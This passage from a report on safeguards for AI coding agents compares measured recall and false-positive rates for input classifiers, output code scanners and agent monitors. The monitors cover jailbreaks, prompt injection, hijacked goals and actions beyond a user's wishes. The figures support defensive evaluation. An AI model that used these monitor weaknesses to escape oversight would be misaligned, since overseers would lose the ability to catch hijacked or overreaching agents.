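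The 2026 contest should be a better guide to coding agents. Amazon (2026) describes systems that plan changes, write code and check the results across whole projects, while red teams look for weaknesses in the applications those systems build. The Illinois and Czech teams both entered again. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six tournament rounds from March to August, a final in September and the winners' announcement in October. A brief search in early December 2026 found no contest results.

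### Comparing the layers

The table below gives the best measured recall for the main kinds of check. It leaves out results from checks that flagged more than half of the acceptable items, such as the 93.8% recall of Semgrep and Bandit on RiskyPy. It also leaves out BlueCodeAgent's near-perfect scores on malicious requests, because the harmless requests in that test were basic programming exercises.

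The rows can't be used to rank the checks because each test has its own definition of harm and many of the best results come from the developers' own test sets. CodeQL, for example, had a recall of 90.5% in a small sample and 34% in a much larger test. PurpCode scored 99.2%, but Qwen3-32B scored 98.3% on the same requests without PurpCode's training.

| Layer and check | Harm covered | Best measured recall | False positives | Test data |
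|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: AlquistCoder's intent classifier | Malicious requests | 95% | 0% to 1.5% | In-house attack program; legitimate contest requests |
| Input: PromptGuard 2 | Explicit jailbreaks and injections | 97.5% | 1% | Meta's private set of English prompts |
| Input: PolicyGuard | Sensitive company data | 96.5% | 3.0% | 927 generated prompts |
| Generation: PurpCode, 32 billion parameters | Malicious requests | 99.2% | 7.3% | CyberSecEval |
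| Generation: training or written rules | Vulnerable code | Not measured | Not measured | Tests report the share of secure code |
| Output: CodeQL | Vulnerable code | 90.5% | About 5% | 40 programs, half of them flagged by CodeQL |
| Output: CodeShield | Vulnerable code | 79% | Not measured | 50 hand-labelled completions per language |
| Output: AlquistCoder's output classifier | Vulnerable code | 66% | 10% | Tournament code labelled by CodeGuru |
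| Output: BlueCodeAgent with Claude and test runs | Vulnerable code | 85% | 36% | 280 vulnerable and safe samples |
| Output: Copilot's match check | Copied licensed code | Not measured | Not measured; at most about 1% | Copilot's overall match rate |
| Agent: AlignmentCheck | Hijacked goals | 83% | 2.5% | 600 scenarios in simulated phone apps |
| Agent: OpenAI's Auto-review | Actions beyond the user's wishes | 90.3% | 0.9% | Synthetic actions; requests that users had approved |
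| Combined: PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck | Prompt injection | 90% | 10.6% | Recorded AgentDojo runs |
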